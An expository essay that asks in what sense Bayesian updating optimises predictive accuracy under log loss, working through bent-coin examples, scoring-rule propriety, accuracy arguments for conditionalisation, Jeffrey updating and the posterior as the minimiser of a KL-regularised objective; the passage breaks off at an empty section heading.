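# Does Bayesian updating optimise predictive accuracy? Log loss, selection among hypotheses, and the meanings of "optimise"

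## Bayes' rule, log loss and the claim that one optimises the other

Bayesian updating revises the weights given to competing hypotheses as observations come in. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the possible observations, and Bayes' rule moves weight towards the hypotheses that assigned a higher probability to what happened. Log loss, or the logarithmic score, measures the accuracy of a probability forecast as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a lower figure is better. With each observation, Bayes' rule changes the logarithm of the ratio of two hypotheses' weights by exactly the difference between their log losses, so it is natural to conclude that Bayesian updating optimises predictive accuracy.

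Abram Demski raised a doubt about this conclusion in *Partial Agency* (abramdemski, 2019), a sequence of six LessWrong posts in which he set out to take apart his own concept of agency. The last post, "Bayesian Evolving-to-Extinction", concerns a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses can influence the events they predict. Demski put the word "optimize" in quotation marks there, and explained in a footnote, written in 2020, that such words are ambiguous but he had no better vocabulary. He wrote that the sense in which Bayesian updates optimise for anything is "pretty unclear when you think about it", although he granted that there is a big temptation to say that they optimise for predictive accuracy as measured by log loss.

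Demski left the matter there. Taking it further requires exact definitions, and a small example on which to try them.

### Two bent coins

Suppose a woman has a bent coin and knows that it lands heads with probability either 0.8 (hypothesis A) or 0.2 (hypothesis B). She has no reason to favour either hypothesis. In general, a hypothesis h is a rule that assigns a probability p_h(x) to each possible next observation x. The rule may depend on earlier observations, though A and B do not.

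The prior weight π(h) is the probability she gives to h before any data, here one half for each coin. The posterior weight w_n(h) is the probability she gives to h after n observations. The likelihood of h on an observation is the probability h gave to that observation before it was made. The Bayesian forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current posterior weights. Before the first toss, it gives heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

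Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the likelihood and then divides all the weights by a common factor, so that they again sum to one:

w_n(h) = w_{n−1}(h) · p_h(x_n) / Σ_g w_{n−1}(g) · p_g(x_n)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses g. Suppose the first toss comes up heads. Coin A gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and coin B gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2. The forecast for heads on the next toss is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The denominator, 0.5, equals the Bayesian forecast for heads before the toss, because both are the same weighted average.

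Log loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. On that first head, A had a log loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.223, B had −ln 0.2 = 1.609, and the Bayesian forecast had −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The cumulative log loss is the sum over n rounds, written L_n(h) for a hypothesis h and L_n for the Bayesian forecast. If the next two tosses are heads and then tails, the figures are as follows.

| Tosses so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Next forecast for heads | L_n(A) | L_n(B) | L_n |
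|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.680 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| H H | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.765 | 0.446 | 3.219 | 1.079 |
| H H T | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.680 | 2.056 | 3.442 | 2.526 |

### From likelihoods to losses

Applying Bayes' rule n times in a row multiplies the prior weight of h by every likelihood that h has earned, and divides by whatever makes the weights sum to one. Since the log loss on a round is −ln p_h(x), the likelihood on that round is the exponential of minus the loss. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so the product of all n likelihoods is exp(−L_n(h)). The posterior weight is therefore

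w_n(h) = π(h) · exp(−L_n(h)) / Z_n, where Z_n = Σ_g π(g) · exp(−L_n(g)).

The table confirms this. After three tosses, exp(−2.056) is 0.128 and exp(−3.442) is 0.032, a ratio of four to one, which matches the weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With equal priors, the odds between two hypotheses depend only on the difference between their losses. Each nat by which A's loss is lower than B's multiplies the odds in favour of A by e, about 2.72. A hypothesis that gave probability zero to something that happened has an infinite log loss and a weight of zero from then on.

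The quantity Z_n is the average of the hypotheses' likelihoods on the whole sequence, with the prior weights as weights. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood. It also records how the Bayesian forecast has done. When a new observation arrives, Z_n equals Z_{n−1} multiplied by Σ_g w_{n−1}(g) · p_g(x_n), which is the probability the Bayesian forecast gave to that observation. Z starts at one. After n rounds it is thus the product of all the probabilities that the Bayesian forecast gave to what happened, and taking minus the logarithm of both sides yields

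L_n = −ln Σ_h π(h) · exp(−L_n(h)).

For the three tosses, the prior-weighted average likelihood is 0.5 × 0.128 + 0.5 × 0.032 = 0.08. The successive forecasts gave probabilities of 0.5 to the first head, 0.68 to the second and 0.235 to the tail, and their product is also 0.08. The negative logarithm of 0.08 is 2.526, the last entry in the table.

Zhdanov and Kalnishkan (2011), in *An Identity for Kernel Ridge Regression*, prove the same equation by induction over the rounds, replacing the sum with an integral to cover infinitely many hypotheses. They describe the Bayesian forecast's loss as a generalised average of the hypotheses' losses. In the example, that loss is 2.526, which is lower than 2.749, the ordinary average of 2.056 and 3.442, because exponentiating gives the better predictor more weight. Their proof assumes nothing about the source of the outcomes, which need not come from a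 coin of type A or B, or from any coin. The probabilities serve only as weights and forecasts, and the equation holds for every sequence.

The forecast also equals one sequence's Z divided by another's. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives both this ratio and the posterior-weighted average. The prior-weighted probability of two heads in a row is 0.34 and that of one head is 0.5, so the forecast is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, as in the table. The same paper calls Bayesian model averaging a fundamental technique for building algorithms that work well under log loss, which is a defensible version of the idea that tempted Demski.

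### Why the logarithm and no other function

The logarithm has this role because the probability of a sequence is a product. The probability of heads followed by tails, for example, is the probability of heads multiplied by the probability of tails given that heads came first. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss on the whole sequence is the sum of the losses on single forecasts. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) traces the use of this factorisation to the statistician Philip Dawid, who in his 1984 "prequential" analysis judged a statistical model by its successive one-step predictions.

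Other ways of scoring forecasts lack this property. The Brier score, in its form for several outcomes, adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, counting the actual outcome as 1 and the others as 0. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3, where outcome 2 occurs. Scoring this forecast directly gives a Brier score of 0.78. Scoring it in two stages, first on whether the outcome is 1 or one of the other two (0.5 each), then on which of those two it is (0.6 for outcome 2), gives 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82. With log loss the two totals agree, since 0.3 is 0.5 times 0.6.

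The order of the observations also doesn't affect the total log loss. Had the three tosses come as tails, heads, heads, the Bayesian forecast would have given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.32 and 0.5. The loss on each toss would have been different, but the product of the probabilities is again 0.08. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes (2019) build on this property to prove a uniqueness theorem. For data whose order carries no information, they require the step-by-step scores of a Bayesian model to add up to the score of the whole batch, however the data are ordered or divided. For ordinary Bayesian inference, only the logarithm of the Bayesian forecast meets this requirement.

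Cumulative log loss also has interpretations outside statistics. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that it is the length of the message needed to record the data, if the code is built from the forecasts. The three tosses take −log₂ 0.08, or about 3.64, bits to record this way, compared with three bits if they are written down as plain heads and tails. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) adds a financial interpretation, in which every strategy for sequential prediction corresponds to an investment strategy, and a smaller loss means a larger gain. If a gambler splits all her money between heads and tails on each toss in proportion to the Bayesian forecast, and the winning part is doubled, she ends the three tosses with 8 × 0.08 = 0.64 of her starting money. Both interpretations give reasons to care about log loss, and they hold for any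 sequential forecaster, Bayesian or not.

### Strict propriety and locality

Whether log loss counts as a measure of accuracy depends on whether it is strictly proper. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster expects to do best only by reporting her actual probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier in 1950, who wanted a score that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest, and credit I. J. Good with the logarithmic score in 1952.

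A scoring rule that pays a forecaster the probability she gave to what happened encourages her to overstate her confidence. If she believes that heads has a probability of 0.8 and reports q, her expected payment is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q. This is largest at q = 1, so she should claim to be certain. Under log loss, her expected loss is smallest when she reports her actual belief, q = 0.8, and a claim of certainty exposes her to an infinite loss if the coin lands tails.

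The general argument splits the expected log loss in two. If the true distribution is p and the forecast is q, then

−Σ_x p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ_x p(x) ln p(x) + Σ_x p(x) ln (p(x)/q(x)).

The first term on the right is the entropy of p, the expected log loss that remains even when forecasting with the true distribution. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with q when p is true. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, the entropy is 0.500 nats. A forecast of 0.68 adds an expected 0.036 nats per toss, a forecast of 0.5 adds 0.193, and a forecast of 0.2 adds 0.832.

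Strict propriety gives forecasters an incentive to report their beliefs honestly, but it does not make those beliefs accurate. A forecaster who is sure that she holds coin B and reports 0.2 has followed the incentive, and she expects a loss of 0.500 per toss. If the coin is actually A, her expected loss under its true probabilities is 1.332 per toss.

Log loss is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what happened. This suits Bayes' rule, which likewise uses only one number from each hypothesis, the probability that hypothesis gave to the actual observation. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, restate a known theorem that any proper score local in this sense must be the log score, up to a positive multiple and a term that depends only on the outcome.

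The theorem requires more than two possible outcomes, and a coin has only two. With two outcomes, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so the Brier score for a single event becomes the square of one minus the probability given to what happened. The score is then both strictly proper and local, so these two properties do not single out one score for a coin. Only the logarithm meets the further requirement that scores add when probabilities multiply.

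### What the algebra leaves open

So far, the only thing shown to be optimal is a forecaster's report of her own probabilities, judged by those same probabilities. The equations for w_n(h) and L_n are identities that rewrite Bayes' rule in terms of losses, and they hold however good or bad the forecasts are. If we replace coin B with a coin C that lands heads with probability 0.9, and ten tosses all come up tails, almost all the weight moves to A, the less bad of the two, as the formula requires. But the Bayesian forecast has a total loss of 16.8 nats, compared with 6.9 for forecasting 0.5 every time.

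A rule can have an exact relation to a score without optimising it. For example, a rule that divides each weight by the likelihood, where Bayes' rule multiplies, satisfies an equally exact equation with exp(+L_n(h)) in place of exp(−L_n(h)), yet it gives the largest relative increase in weight to whichever hypothesis predicted worst. The minus sign in the Bayesian version ensures that hypotheses with lower losses gain weight relative to those with higher losses, but it does not guarantee that the resulting forecasts are the best available.

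Fong and Holmes give a plain explanation of why the fit is so close: the update and the score both use the likelihood function. They regard this as a merit, since one would otherwise learn by one criterion and be marked by another. For the present question it also takes away some of the surprise. Agreement between two things computed from the same numbers is weak evidence that one of them is striving after the other. (The same exponential formula accepts other losses, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents the resulting algorithm, exponential weights, as a generalisation of the Bayesian forecast.)

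### Three questions for any claim of optimality

Something is optimal if it does at least as well as the alternatives, by some measure, in some range of circumstances. A claim that Bayesian updating is optimal therefore needs to specify the alternatives, the measure and the circumstances.

What minimises log loss depends on what is varied. Strict propriety is defined by holding the forecaster's beliefs fixed and varying what she reports. Maximum likelihood varies the hypothesis to find the one with the smallest loss on the data, and uses no prior. One can also vary the weights on a fixed set of hypotheses, or the whole rule that turns past observations into the next forecast. The best option in one of these comparisons may not be an option in another. For example, choosing A outright after three tosses selects a single hypothesis, whereas Bayes' rule returns weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

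A claim that Bayesian updating optimises predictive accuracy needs to specify whether the loss is that of a single hypothesis or of the Bayesian forecast, and whether it covers one round or all of them. It also needs to name the score, because different proper scores rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.999 while another always gives 0.7. Their expected log losses are 0.69 and 0.44, so the second forecaster does better on log loss. The first does better on the Brier score, because 0.999 is nearer to 0.9. Both scores are strictly proper, so a forecast of 0.9 would have the best expected score under either.

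A loss may be a total on the sequence that actually occurred, an expectation under some distribution, or the worst case over all sequences. If it is an expectation, one has to say whether the probabilities are the forecaster's own or those of the true process. Even on fixed data, the choice of which forecasts to score can change which model wins. Fong and Holmes generated 100 data points scattered around a straight line and compared a model with a constant mean against a model with a sloping line, giving the slope a very vague prior. When they scored every forecast from the first onwards, the constant model won, with a cumulative log loss of 158.8 against 160.8. When they instead fitted each model to half of the points before scoring it, and averaged over ways of dividing the data, the line model won, with 149.7 against 153.2 on the same scale. In the first comparison, the vague prior had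 made the line model's early forecasts so poor that they outweighed its later advantage.

Strict propriety specifies what varies (the forecaster's report), the score (expected log loss) and how possible worlds are weighted (by the forecaster's own probabilities). It doesn't involve updating, so a forecaster who had never heard of Bayes' rule would have the same incentive to report their actual probabilities. Demski was tempted by the claim that Bayesian updates optimise for predictive accuracy in the log-loss sense. That claim specifies a score, but not whose log loss is meant, what the updates are better than, or in which worlds they are better.

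## Expected accuracy by the learner's own prior

Strict propriety concerns a forecaster who reports her probabilities at a single moment. To extend the idea to updating, philosophers hold her prior fixed and vary her plan for responding to evidence. Before the first toss, the woman with the bent coin can decide what probability she will give to heads on the second toss if the first lands heads, and what probability if it lands tails. She can use her prior to calculate the expected loss of each plan and look for the plan with the lowest.

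Coins A and B each repeat their first result with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so her prior also gives a repeat a probability of 0.68. A plan that forecasts a repeat with probability q therefore has an expected log loss of −0.68 ln q − 0.32 ln(1 − q). The table compares three plans by expected log loss and expected Brier score, using the single-event form of the Brier score.

| Plan for the second toss | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
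|---|---|---|
| Ignore the first toss and forecast 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| Forecast a repeat at 0.68 | 0.627 | 0.218 |
| Forecast a repeat at 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.232 |

Bayes' rule produces the forecast of 0.68. Forecasting a repeat at 0.8 means treating the likelier coin as certain after a single toss. That is better than ignoring the toss, but because it is overconfident, its expected log loss is 0.040 nats higher than that of Bayes' rule.

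Using Bayes' rule instead of ignoring the first toss lowers the learner's expected log loss on the second by 0.066 nats. This is the mutual information between the two tosses, the expected reduction in log loss on one from learning the other. Here it equals 0.68 ln(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 ln(0.32/0.5), the KL divergence between her forecast after seeing a toss and the forecast she would otherwise have made. If someone told her which coin she had, her expected loss would fall by 0.193 to 0.500, so one toss provides about a third of that reduction. After two tosses, her expected loss on the third is 0.593. If she had been certain from the start that she held coin A, the first toss would have given her no information about the second, and watching it would not have reduced her expected loss.

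### The proof in five steps

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that the Bayesian plan is the best one in general. Conditionalisation is what philosophers call replacing each probability with the probability conditional on the evidence, as Bayes' rule does. Greaves and Wallace speak of maximising epistemic utility, which is equivalent to minimising loss because utility is loss with the sign reversed.

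Strict propriety allows a forecaster to learn from evidence, even though she expects her present probabilities to do better than any others. Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, explains this by the options she has. A forecast of 0.5 is the best she can make without using the first toss, but a plan lets her forecast depend on how that toss lands. Greaves and Wallace admit only plans that depend on the evidence she will actually have. This excludes a plan to be certain of heads whenever the second toss will land heads, and certain of tails otherwise. That plan would have no loss, but she could follow it only by seeing the second toss in advance.

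Let a state s specify everything at issue, which here is the coin she has and how both tosses land, and let c(s) be its prior probability. The possible pieces of evidence E form a partition, meaning that exactly one is true, and she will learn which. A plan a assigns a new distribution a_E to each E. Let I_s(q) be the loss of a distribution q in state s. The proof is as follows.

1. In state s she receives the evidence E(s) and adopts the distribution that her plan assigns to it. The expected loss of the plan is therefore Σ_s c(s) · I_s(a_{E(s)}).
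2. Each state belongs to exactly one E, so we can group the states by evidence: Σ_E Σ_{s in E} c(s) · I_s(a_E).
3. For a state in E, c(s) equals c(E) · c(s|E), so the sum becomes Σ_E c(E) · [Σ_{s in E} c(s|E) · I_s(a_E)].
4. The expression in square brackets is the expected loss of a_E under the conditional distribution c(·|E). By strict propriety, it is smallest when a_E is c(·|E) itself, and only then.
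5. Changing the plan for one piece of evidence leaves the terms for the others alone, so the plan that minimises every term minimises the total. Any other plan has a higher expected loss, unless it differs only on evidence that had a prior probability of zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* also begins by applying strict propriety to c(·|E), for a single piece of evidence. The proof assumes that the learner's choice of plan does not affect which state is actual. Konek and Levinstein point out in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that early accuracy arguments relied on this assumption, which fails for beliefs that affect their own truth.

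None of these steps uses the logarithm, so every strictly proper score ranks the same plan first. This is why 0.68 comes first in both columns of the table. Proper scores can still rank the inferior plans differently, as they can with imperfect forecasters.

The claim that Demski found tempting is true in one sense. By her own prior, a learner expects her forecasts to have the lowest log loss if she follows the Bayesian plan rather than any other plan that depends only on her evidence. But the same is true of the Brier score, so log loss has no special role in the argument.

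In an older argument, from 1976, Peter M. Brown used no score and instead valued a plan by the practical decisions it would lead to. Suppose that after the first toss someone offers the woman a ticket that pays £1 if the second toss repeats the first. If she had planned to forecast 0.8, she would buy the ticket at 74p, although by her prior she should expect to lose 6p. If she had planned to ignore the toss, she would refuse the ticket at 60p and miss an expected profit of 8p. The Bayesian plan always maximises expected utility by the prior, and sometimes it is the only plan that does (*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization*, 2013).

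### From making a plan to following it

The theorem concerns plans that the woman makes before the evidence arrives. Suppose the first toss lands heads and, against her plan, she becomes certain that she has coin A. She now forecasts heads at 0.8. By her new probabilities, this forecast has an expected log loss of 0.500, compared with 0.536 for the forecast of 0.68 that she had planned. Because log loss is strictly proper, her new forecast minimises expected loss by her new probabilities, just as the planned forecast did by her old ones.

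Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, consider two ways to close this gap. The first is a principle that it is irrational to abandon a plan if the plan already allowed for everything that has happened. The second is to still judge her options by her prior after the toss. They are doubtful about this, because by then she knows something that her prior leaves out.

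They also question whether she has to minimise expected loss. Some decision theorists allow more aversion to risk than expected utility theory does. If she ignores the first toss, her log loss on the second will be 0.693 whatever happens. If she forecasts a repeat with probability 0.68, her loss will be 0.386 if the repeat occurs and 1.139 if it doesn't. A learner who cared most about avoiding the worst outcome would therefore ignore the first toss, and Greaves and Wallace's theorem gives her no reason to do otherwise unless she accepts expected loss as her criterion.

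### An argument without expectations

Pettigrew and Briggs therefore offer an argument that relies neither on expectations nor on a particular prior. The learner chooses a prior and a plan together, and her total loss is the loss of the prior plus the loss of the distribution she adopts after the evidence. One such pair dominates another if its total loss is lower in every possible state. They prove that if the plan in a pair departs from Bayes' rule, some other pair whose plan follows the rule dominates that pair. The theorem holds for any strictly proper score that is continuous and adds up losses over propositions.

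Suppose the woman gives a probability of 0.68 that the second toss will repeat the first, and plans to raise it to 0.8 after the first toss, whichever way it lands. Her total log loss will be 0.609 if there is a repeat and 2.749 if there is not. If she instead gave a repeat a probability of 0.74 both before and after the first toss, both totals would be lower, at 0.602 and 2.694. The steady forecast also has lower total Brier scores, at 0.135 with a repeat and 1.095 without, compared with 0.142 and 1.102 for the changing forecast.

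A bookmaker could exploit the same mistake. He could pay her 68p for a ticket that pays £1 on a repeat, then sell her an identical one for 80p after the first toss. The payouts cancel, so she loses 12p however the coin lands. This is a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets over time that guarantees a loss. Pettigrew and Briggs treat it as the practical counterpart of their argument, just as Brown's argument is the practical counterpart of Greaves and Wallace's.

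On Pettigrew and Briggs's view, failing to plan by Bayes' rule is inconsistent as well as unwise. But she could become consistent either by planning to stay at 0.68 or by raising her present probability to 0.8, and the theorem doesn't determine which she should do. It also doesn't require her to keep her morning opinions in the afternoon. Pettigrew and Briggs compare her to someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes his mind, and sells them to a friend at a small loss. He would have been better off not buying them, but it wasn't irrational to change his mind.

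A learner can also avoid dominance and still be very inaccurate. Suppose a woman gives a probability of 0.01 to the second toss repeating the first, both before and after she sees the first toss. Her prior and plan are consistent, and no alternative does better in every state. But her expected log loss on the second toss would be 3.13 with either coin A or coin B.

Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found an error in another part of the theorem, the claim that no pair even weakly dominates one that follows Bayes' rule. (Weak dominance means never doing worse and sometimes doing better.) He imagines three possible worlds with prior probabilities of 0, ½ and ½, and a learner who will find out whether the first is actual. Probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined, so a plan can count as Bayesian even if it makes her certain of the second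 world when she learns that the first is actual. A plan that instead makes her certain of the first world does better if that world is actual and equally well otherwise. Nielsen repairs the argument by requiring a plan to give probability one to whatever the learner discovers. The coin example avoids this problem because every result has a positive prior probability.

### When the evidence is uncertain

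Suppose the woman glimpses the first toss in poor light, instead of seeing it clearly, and becomes 90% sure that it was heads. Richard Jeffrey proposed that if experience changes the probabilities of the propositions E_i in a partition to q_i, the new probability of any proposition X should be Σ_i q_i · c(X|E_i). Under this rule, her probability for coin A becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, use accuracy to derive a different rule from Jeffrey's. Their rule requires the learner to adopt the distribution that has the lowest expected inaccuracy by her old probabilities, among those that agree with the new evidence. They had argued in a companion paper that the only legitimate measures of inaccuracy are quadratic ones, such as the Brier score. As Levinstein explains in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, Jeffrey's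 rule multiplies the probabilities of all the worlds in E_i by the same factor, while theirs adds the same amount to each, or subtracts it, without letting any probability fall below zero. The two rules give the following results for the glimpse.

| Coin and first toss | Before | Jeffrey's rule | Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, heads | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| B, heads | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
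| A, tails | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B, tails | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Total for coin A | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

As the light improves and her probability for heads approaches one, her probability for coin A approaches 0.8 under Jeffrey's rule, matching Bayes' rule, but 0.65 under the additive rule. Yet if she becomes fully certain of heads, Leitgeb and Pettigrew's principle also gives 0.8, because she then leaves the tails worlds out of the calculation. Her probability for coin A would therefore jump from 0.65 to 0.8 when she went from almost certain of heads to fully certain.

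Levinstein gives a more striking case. You are almost sure that the car behind a door is blue, and you give the existence of ghosts a probability of 0.0005, regardless of the car's colour. The door opens, and in fairly good light you become 99% sure that the car is red. Jeffrey's rule leaves the probability of ghosts unchanged. The additive rule raises it to about 47%, because it adds equal amounts to the probabilities of the two red-car worlds, one with ghosts and one without. If you had learned for certain that the car was red, the probability of ghosts would have stayed at 0.0005. Levinstein concludes that quadratic scores are unacceptable measures of inaccuracy, and notes that the logarithmic score leads to Jeffrey's rule.

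We can see why by writing the new probability of a world w in E_i as q_i · r(w), where r(w) is the new probability of w given E_i. Since the log of a product is a sum, the expected log loss splits into a part that depends only on the q_i, which the evidence has fixed, and an expected loss for r within each E_i. Because log loss is strictly proper, only the old conditional probabilities minimise the second part, which gives Jeffrey's rule. The argument relies on this additivity, which the Brier score lacks.

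The choice of score has no effect when the evidence is certain, but it matters here because the glimpse has ruled out her old distribution, which is the best one by her old probabilities. She has to choose the least bad of the rest, and different strictly proper scores rank those differently.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew acknowledge that their principle agrees with Jeffrey's rule if one adds a condition called Rigidity, which keeps the probabilities conditional on each E_i unchanged. Levinstein thinks this would be ad hoc. He argues that if accuracy is what matters, the learner shouldn't give up expected accuracy to preserve a pattern in her old opinions. One might blame the principle rather than the Brier score, since the principle evaluates new probabilities using old ones that the evidence has made obsolete. Levinstein admits that this is odd, but replies that the problem arises even without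 updating. Someone with the original opinions about cars and ghosts who uses the Brier score expects a person who is 47% confident in ghosts to be more accurate overall than one with the opinions Jeffrey's rule recommends. This seems a good reason to doubt the Brier score as a guide to choosing among flawed distributions. It is a weaker reason to prefer log loss in ordinary updating, where both scores recommend Bayes' rule.

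### Not knowing what one will learn

Greaves and Wallace assume that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition and that the learner will find out which is true. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, argues that a rational person need not satisfy this assumption. Someone about to turn on the radio may think she might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could be raining there without her learning it, for instance if she hears only static.

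Suppose a friend watches the first toss where the woman can't see it. If it lands heads, he texts her the result half the time, and if it lands tails, he never does. If she gets no text and updates only on results she is told, she continues to forecast heads on the second toss at 0.5. But his silence makes it more likely that the first toss was tails. Given silence, the probability that it was heads is 0.25/0.75, or one third. Coin A then has a probability of 0.4, and her forecast for heads on the second toss should be 0.44. Her expected log loss given silence is 0.686 if she forecasts 0.44 and 0.693 if she forecasts 0.5.

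Schoenfield's general result is that when one learns P, the plan with the highest expected accuracy conditions on the fact that one has learned P. She proves this by applying the five-step proof to propositions of the form "P is the whole of what I learn". Exactly one of these will be true, so they always form a partition, even if the propositions one might learn do not.

A Bayesian may respond that silence was part of the evidence, which the learner should have described properly. Schoenfield considers a similar reply, that people learn only about their own experience and always learn everything about it. She points out that this requires a lot, since a listener might fail to notice the newsreader's accent or a pause between two words, even though both are features of her experience. A weaker response is that Bayes' rule is still best once we know what to condition on. But then the learner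 must always be certain of what she has learned, which Schoenfield presents as a drawback for anyone who bases rationality on expected accuracy.

### What the expectation takes from the prior

The expected saving of 0.066 nats is a figure that the woman's prior gives for a plan based on that same prior. If the coin is in fact fair, a repeat has a probability of 0.5, and the Bayesian plan has an expected log loss of 0.763. She would have done better to ignore the first toss, at 0.693. Her prior had no room for a fair coin, so nothing in her calculation could have warned her. (Some guarantees for the Bayesian forecast hold for every sequence and don't depend on such expectations, but they compare it with the hypotheses she already has.)

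The learner might suspect that she was wrong to start by dividing her probability evenly between the two coins. Carr argues that the accuracy approach has trouble making sense of this kind of doubt. In her example, Jane gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5, and then a reliable friend tells her that someone has almost certainly put a drug in her tea that makes people's probabilities too high or too low for their evidence. Jane was not drugged and is perfectly rational, but she cannot know this, and it seems that she ought to have doubts. Yet if rationality consists in following the right decision rule with the right measure of accuracy, and ideally rational people know both, they can work out which priors and plans are rational and have no reason to doubt either. Schoenfield's result removes uncertainty about the evidence as well.

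Carr traces the problem to how these arguments represent the learner's options. She argues that under a different representation, a learner can be rationally uncertain about their evidence, though she allows that rational uncertainty about priors and plans may be impossible. Her objection is to the idea that a proof which takes the prior as given can fully explain what makes a learner rational, not to the proof itself.

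Demski raised a similar issue with a commenter who defended Bayes' rule as the optimal update policy for minimising log loss given a prior. He replied that this optimality is worth having only if we believe something like the "grain of truth" condition, that the true hypothesis has positive prior weight. The commenter conceded that the true hypothesis, or one good enough, must have some weight, and that nothing can guarantee this. The five-step proof doesn't need the condition, because it computes every expectation from the prior, whether or not the prior includes the truth. But without the condition, as the fair coin example shows, the learner has much less reason to care about expectations computed from her prior, which is why Demski wants it.

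He also objected that the result covers only information that arrives as propositions learned with certainty. The commenter answered that uncertain evidence becomes certain if the message itself is treated as the event, so the woman could condition on having had that particular glimpse. If such a glimpse is nine times as likely after heads as after tails, Bayes' rule gives heads 0.9 and coin A 0.74, as Jeffrey's rule does. Demski accepted that any update can be described this way, but he pointed out that the likelihoods sometimes come from the update, so they cannot be used to calculate it.

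He meant that a person can improve her prior by thinking, without observing anything new. The woman might work out from the shape of the bend that her coin should land heads about 70% of the time. She could have done this before any toss, but the plans that Greaves and Wallace compare don't include it because they depend only on what she observes. The commenter agreed that mathematical reasoning is different, because it is hard to say what the likelihoods would be. He added the example of a wartime enemy that deliberately sends you true information about where its forces are. You have no model of how likely the enemy was to send it, so you have no likelihood to put into Bayes' rule.

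Demski's remaining objection was that, besides low expected loss, we want a forecaster to be calibrated, meaning that events she gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time, and we want her probabilities to converge. The commenter proposed to include calibration by giving weights to models of the evidence as well as to hypotheses, so that well-calibrated models would come to dominate. Demski said he did not follow this. The commenter also wondered how serious the failure to converge was, since Demski's example needed two hypotheses that were wrong by exactly the same amount. Demski's main worry was an adversary who chooses the evidence to keep the probabilities from converging, and he thought that in mathematics even ordinary evidence would prevent convergence.

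## The posterior as the solution to a minimisation problem

An optimality claim can also start after the evidence has arrived. Suppose the first toss has landed heads, and the woman with the bent coin may now put any weights she likes on coins A and B. Let q(h) be the weight she chooses for hypothesis h, where the weights are never negative and sum to one. If she cared only about how well the coins predicted that toss, she would put all her weight on A, which had a log loss of 0.223 against B's 1.609. If she cared only about staying close to her prior, she would leave the weights at one half each. Bayes' rule gives 0.8 and 0.2, and these are exactly the weights that minimise the following sum:

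F(q) = Σ_h q(h) · L_n(h) + KL(q, π), where KL(q, π) = Σ_h q(h) ln (q(h)/π(h)).

The sum over L_n(h) is the q-weighted average of the hypotheses' cumulative log losses. Walker (2006), in *Bayesian inference via a minimization rule*, describes the posterior as a compromise between the prior, which minimises one term of the objective, and putting all the weight on the maximum-likelihood hypothesis, which minimises the other.

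| Weight on A after one head | Average of the losses | KL from the prior | F(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the prior) | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 (the posterior) | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 1 (certainty) | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |

The tie at 0.916 is an accident of these numbers.

To prove the general result, we put both terms under one logarithm:

F(q) = Σ_h q(h) ln [q(h) / (π(h) · exp(−L_n(h)))].

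The denominator is the prior weight times the likelihood of all the data, which equals Z_n · w_n(h). Taking Z_n out of the logarithm gives

F(q) = KL(q, w_n) − ln Z_n.

The last term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals w_n, so the posterior is the only minimiser. In the table, F exceeds its minimum by 0.223 at both the prior and certainty, and this excess is the KL divergence of each from the posterior. *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2022) gives essentially this proof for continuous parameters.

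The minimum of F is −ln Z_n, which equals L_n, the cumulative log loss of the Bayesian forecast. The posterior minimises F but not this loss, because the woman made the forecast before the toss, using her prior weights. The loss stays at 0.693 whatever weights q she adopts afterwards, and her choice of q affects only how far F lies above this figure.

### Gibbs and Zellner

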